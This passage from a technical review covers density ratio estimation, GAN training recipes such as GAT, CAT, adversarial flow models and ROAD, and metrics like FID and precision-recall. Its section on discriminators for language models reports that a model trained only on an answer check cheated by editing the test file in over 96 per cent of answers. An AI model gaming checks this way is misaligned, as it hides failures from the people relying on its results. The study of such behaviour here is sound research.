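| 160 dimensions, same mean | 40 | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| 160 dimensions, shifted | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
| 320 dimensions, same mean | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, shifted | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

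Telescoping does fairly well on the larger problems when the means are equal but poorly when they differ. The multinomial method's estimates are much closer to the true values, though they can still be 20 per cent too high or 10 per cent too low. In high dimensions it used at most 5 intermediate distributions, compared with up to 15 for telescoping. On the character grids, the multinomial method's features gave almost 100 per cent accuracy. Telescoping reached only 91 and 85 per cent in this comparison, well below the figure in the original paper, so its performance seems to depend a lot on the implementation.

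Srivastava and colleagues prove, assuming unlimited data, that the formula holds wherever any of the classes has samples, and conclude that the mismatch is gone. With limited data, however, real samples provide almost no information about $h_{\text{gen}}$ where we need it, and the form of the function determines its values there. At a typical real sample 40 nats away from the generated data, the correct probability of the generated class is at most about $4\times10^{-18}$, and an estimate a thousand times too large would change the loss by less than $10^{-14}$.

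In these tests the outputs were quadratic, which is again correct for normal distributions. When Srivastava and colleagues kept the quadratic form but replaced one or both distributions with heavier-tailed ones, the estimates stayed within about 10 per cent of the truth. This suggests that the estimates can tolerate small departures from the assumed form, but photographs depart from it much more.

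### From steps to a continuous path

With more and more intermediate distributions, neighbouring densities become nearly equal, and the sum of log ratios turns into an integral. Let $t$ be the position along the path, from 0 at the generated data to 1 at the real data. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

The integrand is called the time score. In the 40-nat example with $\alpha_t=t$, the time score at a typical real sample is $80(1-t)$. It falls linearly from 80 to 0, and its integral is 40.

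The first method to use this limit, DRE-∞, appeared in 2022. Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, explain how it trains one network $s(x,t)$ to approximate the time score. We would like to minimise the average of $(s-\partial_t\log p_t)^2$, but $p_t$ is unknown. Expanding the square leaves the unknown only in the cross term and in a constant that doesn't affect training. Since $p_t\,\partial_t\log p_t=\partial_t p_t$, integration by parts moves the derivative in the cross term from the density to the network, and the loss becomes

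$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[s(x,0)]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[s(x,1)]+\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x\sim p_t}\big[2\,\partial_t s(x,t)+s(x,t)^2\big].$$

Every term is now an average over samples. But training is slow, because it has to differentiate the network with respect to $t$ and then differentiate the result with respect to the weights.

Using the trained network is also slow, since the integral needs its value at many positions $t$. In the 40-nat example, averaging the exact time score at $t=0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$ gives 44 nats instead of 40. Yu and colleagues prove that this kind of error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of evaluations if the time score changes smoothly along the path. Their bound also has a separate term for the network's own error, which more evaluations don't remove.

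### Faster training with conditional paths

Yu and colleagues also remove the double differentiation. Suppose the path starts from standard normal noise. We don't know the density of the mixtures as a whole, but we do know the density of the mixtures made from one particular real sample $x_1$. It is normal with mean $\alpha_t x_1$ and variance $1-\alpha_t^2$ in each of $D$ coordinates. Its time score has a formula:

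$$\frac{\alpha_t\alpha_t'}{1-\alpha_t^2}\big(D-\|\epsilon\|^2\big)+\frac{\alpha_t'}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}}\,\epsilon^\top x_1,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{x-\alpha_t x_1}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}}.$$

The average of this target over all the real samples that could have produced $x$ equals the time score of the whole mixture, so a network trained on these targets by ordinary regression learns that score.

Each training step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15 on normal distributions, and 58 instead of 347 on MNIST. On MNIST, the method worked only when it predicted each coordinate's contribution separately and then added them up. It fit slightly better than DRE-∞, at 1.26 versus 1.30 bits per pixel, but this difference means little because the estimated density may not integrate to 1. The usual correction gave log normalizing constants from −1,100 to 650 depending on a step size, a range that amounts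 to more than 3 bits per pixel for an MNIST image.

The targets become very noisy near the real data. At $\alpha_t=0.99$, chance alone makes the target for a 784-pixel image vary by about 2,000 nats per unit of $\alpha_t$. Yu and colleagues give these targets little weight, which stabilises training but leaves the network less constrained near the real data.

### Fewer evaluations with secants

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment*, train a network $u(x,l,t)$ to give the average time score over a whole interval from $l$ to $t$, which they call the secant. The value of $u(x,0,1)$ is then the log ratio, and one evaluation can replace the integral. To find a training target, write $(t-l)\,u$ as the integral of the time score from $l$ to $t$ and differentiate with respect to $t$:

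$$u(x,l,t)+(t-l)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}(x,l,t)=\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x).$$

Training adjusts $u$ until the left side matches the conditional targets of Yu and colleagues. Long intervals make training unstable at first because the interval length multiplies a derivative that is still inaccurate, so training starts with short intervals and gradually lengthens them.

The derivative has to hold $x$ fixed, but the printed algorithm also moves $x$ along the path. The network would therefore learn an average that comes to zero over the real data, however far apart the distributions are. The published results suggest that the experiments did hold $x$ fixed, but anyone who reimplements the method should check this.

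Chen and colleagues compared their method with DRE-∞ and with D³RE, an earlier method of theirs that adds noise along the path. The task was again to estimate the mutual information of correlated normal variables, in 40 to 160 dimensions. The table shows the absolute error in nats, with errors above 10 per cent of the true value in bold. All the secant alignment results in the table use the same training setting.

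| Method | Evaluations | 10 nats | 20 nats | 30 nats | 40 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRE-∞ | 2 | **8.6** | **16.8** | **24.8** | **34.9** |
| | 5 | **1.7** | **2.7** | **5.0** | **8.4** |
| | 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| D³RE | 2 | **1.6** | 1.9 | 2.5 | **22.4** |
| | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | **8.8** |
| | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 | **7.7** |
| | 50 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | **7.6** |
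| Secant alignment | 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| | 5 | **1.9** | **2.5** | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| | 10 | **1.1** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| | 50 | 0.9 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.1 |

DRE-∞ breaks down with five or fewer evaluations at every gap, but the same network is within 7 per cent with ten, so its main problem is the integration. D³RE breaks down at 40 nats, and going from 10 to 50 evaluations hardly changes its error, so the learned time score itself must be wrong. Secant alignment is the best of the three with two evaluations, but at the smallest gap it is less accurate with five evaluations than with two.

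Secant alignment is also sensitive to how it is trained. Training only on intervals of zero length gave an estimate of 83 nats when the true value was 30. Drawing positions along the path uniformly, instead of favouring the less noisy ones, gave an estimate of 29 nats when the true value was 40. Both estimates used two evaluations. With ten or more evaluations, DRE-∞ is a reasonable and simpler choice for gaps of this size.

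### One-step estimation

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, avoid numerical integration by building the time score from fixed functions of $t$:

$$s(x,t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}h_k(x)\,g_k(t).$$

The network computes only the coefficients $h_k(x)$. Each $g_k$ is a bump centred at a different position on the path, and its integral $\bar g_k$ has a closed form. The log ratio is therefore $\sum_k h_k(x)\,\bar g_k$, and computing it takes one pass through the network.

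The bumps overlap because a standard set of orthogonal functions, such as a constant and a series of cosines, would make the whole log ratio depend on a single coefficient. Every function in such a set except the constant integrates to zero.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the method with 400 bumps took 38 seconds to evaluate the ratio, compared with 284 for DRE-∞, and 38 seconds for a pass through the training data, compared with 66. It also fitted real tabular data at least as well as its competitors. The comparison comes from the group that developed the method, as do the secant results.

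The accompanying theory separates four sources of error: too few bumps, a network that cannot represent the coefficients, too few samples and incomplete training. Adding bumps reduces only the first and can increase the error from too few samples. The theory also assumes that every density along the path stays above a positive constant throughout a bounded region, so no part of that region can be empty.

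### Going through noise instead

*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* connects each distribution by a path to the same noise distribution, rather than connecting the two directly. It applies this method to single-cell data, which record the gene activity of individual cells. The ratio shows, for example, whether a cell is more typical of treated or untreated tissue.

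The method trains one flow model, which turns noise into cells by moving each point with a velocity that depends on the experimental condition. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the velocities for the numerator and the denominator, and $p_t$ and $p_t'$ the densities they produce. Probability is conserved as it moves, so $\partial_t p_t=-\nabla\cdot(p_t u)$, and the same holds for $p_t'$. If we follow a point that moves with velocity $u$, the log ratio at that point changes at the rate

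$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{p_t'(x_t)}=\nabla\cdot(u'-u)+(u'-u)^\top\nabla\log p_t'(x_t).$$

The log density ratio starts at zero because both distributions begin as the same noise. Tracing a data point back to the noise and adding up the changes in the log ratio along that path gives its value at the point.

Calculating the two densities separately would take two such integrals, each with its own numerical error. Another advantage over telescoping is that one trained model can compare any two conditions. With 20 conditions, telescoping would need a new set of classifiers for each of the 190 possible pairs.

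However, the model has to learn every distribution well, a harder task that direct ratio estimation was meant to avoid. The derivation also assumes that both densities are positive in the same places. If a treated cell looks like nothing in the untreated sample, $u'$ and $\nabla\log p_t'$ at that cell are extrapolations. Even in good conditions, the gradient is unstable close to the data because calculating it from the velocity means dividing by a number near zero, so the method trains a second network to predict the gradient.

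### Many noise levels in a GAN

A GAN can use intermediate distributions too. Diffusion-GAN, which Koike, Nakagawa and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling-based Data Augmentation for Generative Models and its Theoretical Extension*, take apart, trains one discriminator on many noise levels. It shrinks each real or generated sample $x$ towards zero and adds noise:

$$y=s_t\,x+\sqrt{1-s_t^2}\;\sigma\epsilon,$$

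where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $s_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the level $t$ rises. The discriminator receives $t$ along with $y$, so it can learn a separate density ratio for each level.

In the earlier example with all the real data at 0 and all the generated data at 1, setting $\sigma=0.5$ gives a divergence of 8.5 nats at $s_t=0.9$ and 0.7 at $s_t=0.5$. The noisier levels give the generator a usable gradient while its samples are still far from the data, and the less noisy levels help it match finer detail later. Diffusion-GAN averages the generator's loss over the levels, rather than multiplying the ratios together as telescoping does.

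The range of levels adapts during training by the same kind of rule as the strength of augmentation in ADA.

Koike and colleagues tested which part of this approach helps. They trained small GANs on 80 points from eight clusters arranged in a circle, first changing only the scale of the real and generated data. At the original scale or larger, the generator covered the clusters early but later lost some of them. At a quarter of the original scale, the discriminator's slopes were smaller and training was steadier, but a run that started badly did not recover.

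Training on many scales at once, with an adaptive range, combined the advantages of both. It was stable without noise, and one run with a little noise ($\sigma=0.05$) seemed less stable. Noise smoothed the discriminator when the scale was fixed but made little difference when the scale varied. The paper's own method, Scale-GAN, therefore rescales the data without adding noise. It also penalises the variance of the discriminator's outputs, which takes less computation than the gradient penalty it replaces. The paper reports better results than existing methods on image benchmarks.

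Rescaling probably works by reducing the discriminator's slope. If the discriminator receives $0.25x$ instead of $x$, its gradient with respect to $x$ is a quarter of its gradient with respect to its input. Rescaling would then act like the slope limits of the previous section. It cannot work by making the distributions overlap, because it is invertible and leaves the density ratio unchanged. The experiment that isolates rescaling has only 80 points in two dimensions, where samples are never as sparse as in images, so noise may still matter more for high-dimensional data.

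### Sparse data and empty regions on the path

Splitting does not add real samples. Mixing 50,000 photographs with noise can produce any number of intermediate images, but they all come from the same photographs, so the minimax limit still applies.

The shortage is worst at the last step, next to the real data. At $\alpha_k=0.99$, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.14. As with instance noise, this is far too little to prevent memorisation. The earlier steps don't make up for this, because they contain no fine detail. The ripple in the earlier example has lost more than half its height at $\alpha_k=0.995$, so nearly all the information about it is in the hardest part of the path to learn.

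The path can also create a new gap. Suppose the real and generated data both consist of two clusters, at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the real samples are in the cluster at 10, but only a tenth of the generated ones are. The KL divergence is half a nat, and the log ratio at 10 is $\log 5\approx1.6$, which a single classifier can estimate easily.

Mixing the samples with equal weights of $1/\sqrt2$ puts pairs from the same cluster near ±14.1 and pairs from different clusters near 0, which leaves very few near 10. Along this path, the log density at 10 falls by 9.3 nats and then rises by 10.9. A telescoping estimate therefore has to recover a net change of 1.6 nats from two much larger changes, with few samples near 10 in the middle of the path. With weights of $1-t$ and $t$, some samples would stay near 10 along the whole path, although the variance would then change.

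Several of the theorems assume that this situation does not occur. One-step estimation requires densities bounded away from zero, and the bound of Yu and colleagues grows with how abruptly the time score changes along the path. They describe finding the best path as an open problem. Adding noise, as D³RE does, ensures that no region is completely empty, but some regions can still have too little density to sample.

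Moving the samples themselves has a related limit. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (Liu, 2026) estimates a log ratio together with a direction of movement, shifts one distribution a small step towards the other, and repeats until held-out data no longer show a clear difference. This works well in principle for the 40-nat shift, where ten steps that each cover a tenth of the remaining distance reduce the gap to about 5 nats. But in the two-cluster example, 40 per cent of the generated samples would have to cross 20 units of nearly empty space, and Liu notes that small steps can limit how much probability moves between separated clusters.

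A single classifier's accuracy on held-out data is therefore worth checking before splitting a gap. If the accuracy is well below 100 per cent, as it would be for the two clusters, the distributions already overlap and a path can only make the problem harder. If splitting is necessary, repeating the estimate with a different way of mixing can reveal errors. The true ratio does not depend on the path, so if the two estimates differ greatly, at least one of them is wrong.

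## Assembling a training run and judging the result

A working GAN combines several of the remedies above. Two image systems from 2026 are easy to compare because they use the same dataset and autoencoder. Hyun, Lee and Heo built the Generative Adversarial Transformer (GAT) in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2026), and Lin and colleagues built the adversarial flow model. Both generate 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet images of a requested class in a single pass through the generator.

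| Choice | GAT | Adversarial flow model |
|---|---|---|
| Data space | Autoencoder codes of 4,096 values | The same |
| Generator's input | 64 random numbers | 4,096 random numbers |
| Discriminator | Transformer, 468 million weights | Transformer, 671 million weights |
| Loss | Paired loss, as in R3GAN | The same, plus a small penalty that keeps the logits centred on zero |
| Gradient penalties | Approximate R1 and R2 | Approximate R1 and R2 on a quarter of each batch |
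| Extra supervision | Noisy intermediate outputs, and features from a pretrained network | Outputs kept close to the input noise, and guidance from a classifier |
| Against memorisation | DiffAugment | Augmentation, and restoring earlier discriminators |
| Best one-step FID | 2.18 after 60 epochs | 2.38 after 125 epochs, or 1.94 with a deeper generator |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. The autoencoder's codes have 48 times fewer values than the pixels, so training takes much less compute. Using codes probably does little to reduce the shortage of neighbours, because a code that can reconstruct the image has to keep most of the image's intrinsic dimensions.

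### What mattered in GAT

Besides telling real images from generated ones, GAT's discriminator learns to predict the features that DINOv2, a frozen pretrained network, computes for each real image. This task gives the discriminator 257 feature vectors per image to learn from, compared with one bit from the usual real-or-generated label. The table shows FID with and without the task, measured on 5,000 generated images.

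| Generator | Epochs | Without DINOv2 features | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 51.43 | 30.09 |
| Small | 20 | 38.99 | 22.08 |
| Base | 10 | 35.67 | 23.07 |

Three more runs of the small model with different random seeds gave FIDs between 28.9 and 31.2 after 10 epochs, so the improvement is much larger than the variation between seeds. The discriminator also has to keep training on the task. When Hyun and colleagues dropped the task partway through training, FID rose from 15.6 to 17.7.

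The learning rate mattered just as much. Suppose a layer computes $w^\top x$, and the loss has slope $g$ with respect to that output. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output for the same $x$ by $-\eta g\|x\|^2$. If the layer's $C$ inputs each have unit variance, $\|x\|^2$ is about $C$, so at the same learning rate, a network twice as wide changes its outputs twice as much per step. GAT therefore makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. When the base model used the small model's learning rate, which was twice its own, training diverged and FID was 56.7 instead of 15.6.

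GAT also supervises the generator's early layers, which otherwise contributed almost nothing to the image. The generator produces four outputs at different depths. GAT scales down the first three and mixes them with noise before passing them to the discriminator, with the most noise in the earliest, so the early layers only have to get the coarse structure right. Shrinking the intermediate images instead of adding noise gave worse results than leaving them out altogether. This is probably because the discriminator could check whether the images of different sizes matched, which is easier than judging whether they looked real.

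The same team's next system, CAT, instead avoids this shortcut by showing the discriminator four sizes of each image but preventing it from comparing them (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026, *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*). This alone lets the four outputs drift towards different pictures, so the training loss also penalizes the generator when its early outputs differ from its final one. The penalty improved the base model's FID from 5.43 to 4.06. The largest CAT reached an FID of 1.56 after 60 epochs with less than half of GAT's training computation, and its discriminator has a tenth as many weights as its generator.

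### A generator with one right answer

Lin and colleagues argue that GANs are hard to train because the adversarial loss does not determine which noise vector should produce which image. Suppose the noise and the data both follow a standard normal distribution. Then $G(z)=z$ and $G(z)=-z$ both reproduce the data perfectly, and in higher dimensions so does every rotation. The discriminator has no reason to prefer any of them, so the generator can keep drifting from one to another. Their remedy is a transport loss,

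$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac1n\|G(z)-z\|^2\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates. It equals 0 for the first map and 4 for the second. With normal noise, a theorem by the mathematician Yann Brenier guarantees that exactly one map produces the data at the lowest such cost.

With a gradient-penalty weight of 0.25, FID after 20 epochs was 175 without the transport loss, 54 with a transport-loss weight of 0.2 and 157 with a transport-loss weight of 0.5. The loss is needed mainly at the start, and it also pulls the generator towards returning the noise unchanged. After 100 epochs, a constant transport-loss weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, while reducing the weight gradually to 0.01 gave 8.51 and reducing it to zero gave 8.69.

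Lin and colleagues warn against showing the discriminator the noise vector along with the image. Training pairs real images with noise vectors at random, so the discriminator would learn that every noise vector goes with every image, a condition no generator can satisfy.

The final FID of 2.38 depends heavily on guidance, in which a separate classifier trained on ImageNet rewards the generator for images that clearly belong to the requested class. The largest model scored 3.98 without guidance or augmentation, 3.86 with augmentation alone, and 2.54 with guidance alone.

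Making the generator deeper while keeping the discriminator at 28 layers improved the results further. Passing the data through the same 28 layers two or four times gives a generator with 56 or 112 layers and the same number of weights. These generators reached 2.08 and 1.94, slightly better than 28-layer models that generate an image in two or four separate steps.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the transport loss, the discriminator can still separate the samples so well that the generator's gradient vanishes. When training stalled, they reloaded the discriminator from an earlier checkpoint. In the largest one-step model, FID had reached 4.81 before they began reloading and fell to 3.98 within 10 epochs, although they also lowered the learning rate.

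### Distilling an existing model with ROAD

Adversarial training can also speed up a model that already generates good images. ROAD, released in October 2026, starts from the weights of a text-to-image diffusion model, which normally needs dozens of steps per image, and trains the model to produce an image in one step. Besides those weights, training requires only captioned real images and a critic.

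The critic takes features from DINOv3, another frozen network, after a random linear mixing meant to keep the critic from relying on a few dominant features. Earlier methods drew this mixing once. Li and colleagues found that with a fixed mixing, training improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline and improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Adding their gradient penalty, applied to each logit separately, improved it further to 11.03.

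They attribute the decline to the generator and critic adapting to one fixed mixing of the features. They report that the critic's average logits on real and generated images differed by about 5 with the mixing used in training and by almost nothing with a new one. This is weak evidence, because scrambling the inputs of any trained network would ruin its output. New linear classifiers trained on the mixed features provided a better test. These classifiers separated real from generated images less well under the mixing used in training than under a new one, so the generator had corrected the faults that were visible under the training mixing and left others.

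Each new mixing returns the critic's separation to nearly zero, and the critic has to learn again. Reloading an old discriminator probably helps the adversarial flow model for the same reason.

A larger feature network was not always better. With DINOv3 networks of three sizes, the smallest gave an FID of 15.14, the middle one 12.08 and the largest 16.33.

### Discriminators for language models

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a discriminator's gradient cannot pass back through it to the generator as it does through an image. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning instead. Their method, VARL, is for tasks where a program can check the answer but cannot check its style. For an answer $y$, the reward is

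$$R(y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(\varphi(y)),$$

where $\varphi$ extracts the features to compare with human examples. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks, so the discriminator only needs to learn from answers that pass.

The discriminator's score is between 0 and 1, so one confident judgement cannot dominate an update. If $P$ and $Q$ are the feature distributions of human and passing generated answers, the optimal discriminator's average score on the generated answers is $\tfrac12-\tfrac14\Delta(P,Q)$, where $\Delta$ is the LeCam divergence. VARL therefore reduces the same bounded divergence as the LeCam penalty for images.

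The features limit what the discriminator can exploit. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories varied widely during training. When it read short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead, training was steadier and the stories earned higher rewards. But the generator gets no signal about anything the descriptions leave out.

On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping edits about as small as human ones. Training on the check alone produced similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program. In an arithmetic task where the model could cheat by editing the test file, training on the check alone led to cheating in over 96 per cent of answers, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With VARL, the model cheated in about 1 per cent of answers, although a tenth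 of its example answers contained cheating.

Damani and colleagues cite two related methods that have no answer check. GAD trains a model to imitate a proprietary model using only that model's text, and RARO trains a critic alongside a reasoning model.

### Too few samples, or no fixed target?

GANs may have been hard to scale because the discriminator has too few samples or because, as Lin and colleagues argue, the generator has no fixed target.

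The strongest evidence for the second explanation is that adding the transport loss improved FID from 175 to 54 without any change to the data or the discriminator. Memorisation is also an unlikely cause, because training without the loss failed within 20 passes through ImageNet, whereas BigGAN collapsed after hundreds.

Enlarging GAT's discriminator helped more than enlarging its generator, and a larger discriminator improved CAT's FID after 12 epochs from 5.11 to 4.28. This is further evidence against a simple shortage of data, because adding weights should have made the results worse if memorisation were the main limit. ROAD's late decline looked like overfitting, but the two standard augmentation methods barely changed its best FID, which went from 14.54 to 14.46 with one and 14.38 with the other.

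However, GAT and CAT train successfully with no transport loss, so a fixed target cannot be essential. They have other aids, including features from DINOv2, a network trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Those features may compensate for a shortage of samples, or they may just help the discriminator learn faster. BigGAN's greater stability on a larger dataset also fits the first explanation.

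The two problems probably matter at different times. Early in training, a drifting generator or a badly chosen learning rate can cause failure long before the discriminator has memorised anything. Later, the discriminator separates the samples too easily, and augmentation or reloading helps. Comparing the discriminator's scores on held-out and training data when the run diverges would test this.

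### What FID measures

FID passes real and generated images through a classifier trained on ImageNet and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Like the discriminator in Bond and Doğan's model, it cannot detect a difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

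As with Projected GANs, FID may overstate the quality of images from StyleGAN-XL, whose discriminator uses networks pretrained on ImageNet. The next table, from Hyun and colleagues, adds CLIP-FID, which uses features from a network trained to match images with captions.

| One-step generator | FID | CLIP-FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow (a flow model) | 3.41 | 3.17 | 0.810 | 0.525 |
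| StyleGAN-XL | 2.30 | 2.62 | 0.780 | 0.530 |
| GAT, 40 epochs | 2.96 | 2.21 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
| GAT, 60 epochs | 2.18 | 1.86 | 0.796 | 0.572 |

StyleGAN-XL beats the 40-epoch GAT on FID but loses to it on CLIP-FID.

A low FID does not guarantee that people will prefer the images either. ROAD's one-step version of the text-to-image model SD3.5 has an FID of 13.73, compared with 18.01 for the original model at 40 steps. But it scores slightly lower than the original on three measures that predict human preference and on a test of whether images match their prompts.

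FID also depends on the number of images, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of a large covariance matrix, which raises the score. The FID of GAT's small generator fell from 22.08 with 5,000 images to 15.24 with 50,000, and that of its base generator fell from 15.61 to 9.53. If the excess is inversely proportional to the number of images, about 0.7 points remain even at 50,000. That matters little when comparing two generators that both score 15, but it is a large part of a score of 2.

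### Precision and recall in many dimensions

A single score cannot show whether a generator makes poor images or leaves some kinds out. Precision is the share of generated images that look real, and recall measures coverage, the share of real images that the generator could have produced. In the table above, GAT's FID fell between 40 and 60 epochs while its recall rose and its precision dropped slightly.

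The usual method for calculating precision places a ball around each real image in the feature space of a pretrained network, with a radius equal to the distance to that image's third-nearest real neighbour. Generated images inside at least one ball count as realistic, and precision is the share of generated images that do. Recall swaps the roles of the real and generated images.

This method depends on neighbours, so it weakens with dimension, as neighbour counting does. Suppose we have 10,000 real samples from a standard normal distribution and 10,000 samples from a generator that never produces a negative first coordinate, and so misses half of the distribution. In one dimension, a perfect generator has a recall of 98 per cent and this one has 49 per cent. In 1,000 dimensions, a perfect generator's recall is only about 40 per cent, because samples slightly nearer the centre fall inside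 many balls and most others fall inside none. The flawed generator scores only about one percentage point less, because the half it misses differs in one coordinate out of 1,000, which hardly affects any distance.

Precision can fail even worse. In the same 1,000 dimensions, a generator that always outputs the origin has a precision of 100 per cent, even though the closest real sample is about 29 units away. This happens because the origin is about 32 units from a typical real sample, while that sample's third-nearest neighbour is about 42 units away. Recall detects this fault because the balls around the generated samples have a radius of zero.

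Image features have fewer effective dimensions than this, so the measures are more informative in practice. But the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 has been estimated at up to 26, and in 26 dimensions a cube that holds 3 of 10,000 uniform samples still spans 73 per cent of each coordinate's range. It is worth testing recall before relying on it, by calculating it for held-out real images, then removing a few classes and checking that it falls by about the right amount.

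### Relative density ratios

Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, score every sample separately. They divide the real density $p$ by the average of the real density and the generated density $q$:

$$r(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\tfrac12p(x)+\tfrac12q(x)}$$

The ratio of the real density to the average of the real and generated densities is twice the optimal discriminator score $D^*$, so it lies between 0 and 2. A value near 0 means the generator produces samples there that hardly occur in the real data. A value near 2 means the generator rarely produces samples where real data occur, and a value of 1 means the two densities are equal.

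In a histogram of $r$ over real and generated samples, a cluster of real samples near 2 indicates poor coverage, and a cluster of generated samples near 0 indicates poor fidelity. We can also check which attributes are associated with high or low values of $r$. Xu and colleagues applied this method to handwritten digits, celebrity faces and gut-bacteria data, and found that even generators with good fidelity and coverage produced too many samples in certain regions.

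For an overall score, they use the squared Hellinger distance between $p$ and the average density,

$$1-\int\sqrt{p(x)\cdot\tfrac12\big(p(x)+q(x)\big)}\,dx.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. When they do not overlap, the average density is $p/2$ wherever $p$ is positive, so the value reaches its maximum of $1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.293$.

One experiment compared two one-dimensional normal distributions whose means were 8 standard deviations apart, with 1,000 samples from each. The ordinary ratio at a typical real sample is about $8\times10^{13}$, and the network estimated it so poorly that the resulting Hellinger distance between $p$ and $q$ was far below its correct value of almost 1. The same network estimated the relative version almost exactly.

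Because its range is limited, the relative ratio barely distinguishes one large gap from another. Log ratios of 5 and 32 give relative ratios of 1.987 and 2.000. Converting back to the ordinary ratio with $p/q=r/(2-r)$ also magnifies errors. Estimating $r$ as 1.98 instead of 1.99 roughly halves $p/q$, from 199 to 99. The relative ratio is therefore good for finding faults in a generator but poor for reweighting data or estimating a large divergence.

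It does not avoid the curse of dimensionality either. Xu and colleagues prove that the error falls as $n^{-\tilde\beta/(2\tilde\beta+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. They note that the rate does not depend directly on the dimension, but it does depend on it through $\tilde\beta$, because $1/\tilde\beta$ is the sum of $1/\beta_j$ over all the coordinates, where $\beta_j$ is the smoothness along coordinate $j$. If the smoothness is $\beta$ in every direction, then $\tilde\beta=\beta/d$ and the rate becomes $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the same as the minimax rate for ordinary ratios. The theorem gives a fast rate only when the ratio is rough in just a few directions.

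A network that estimates the relative ratio can also memorise its training samples, so the histogram and the overall score should come from held-out real and generated samples.
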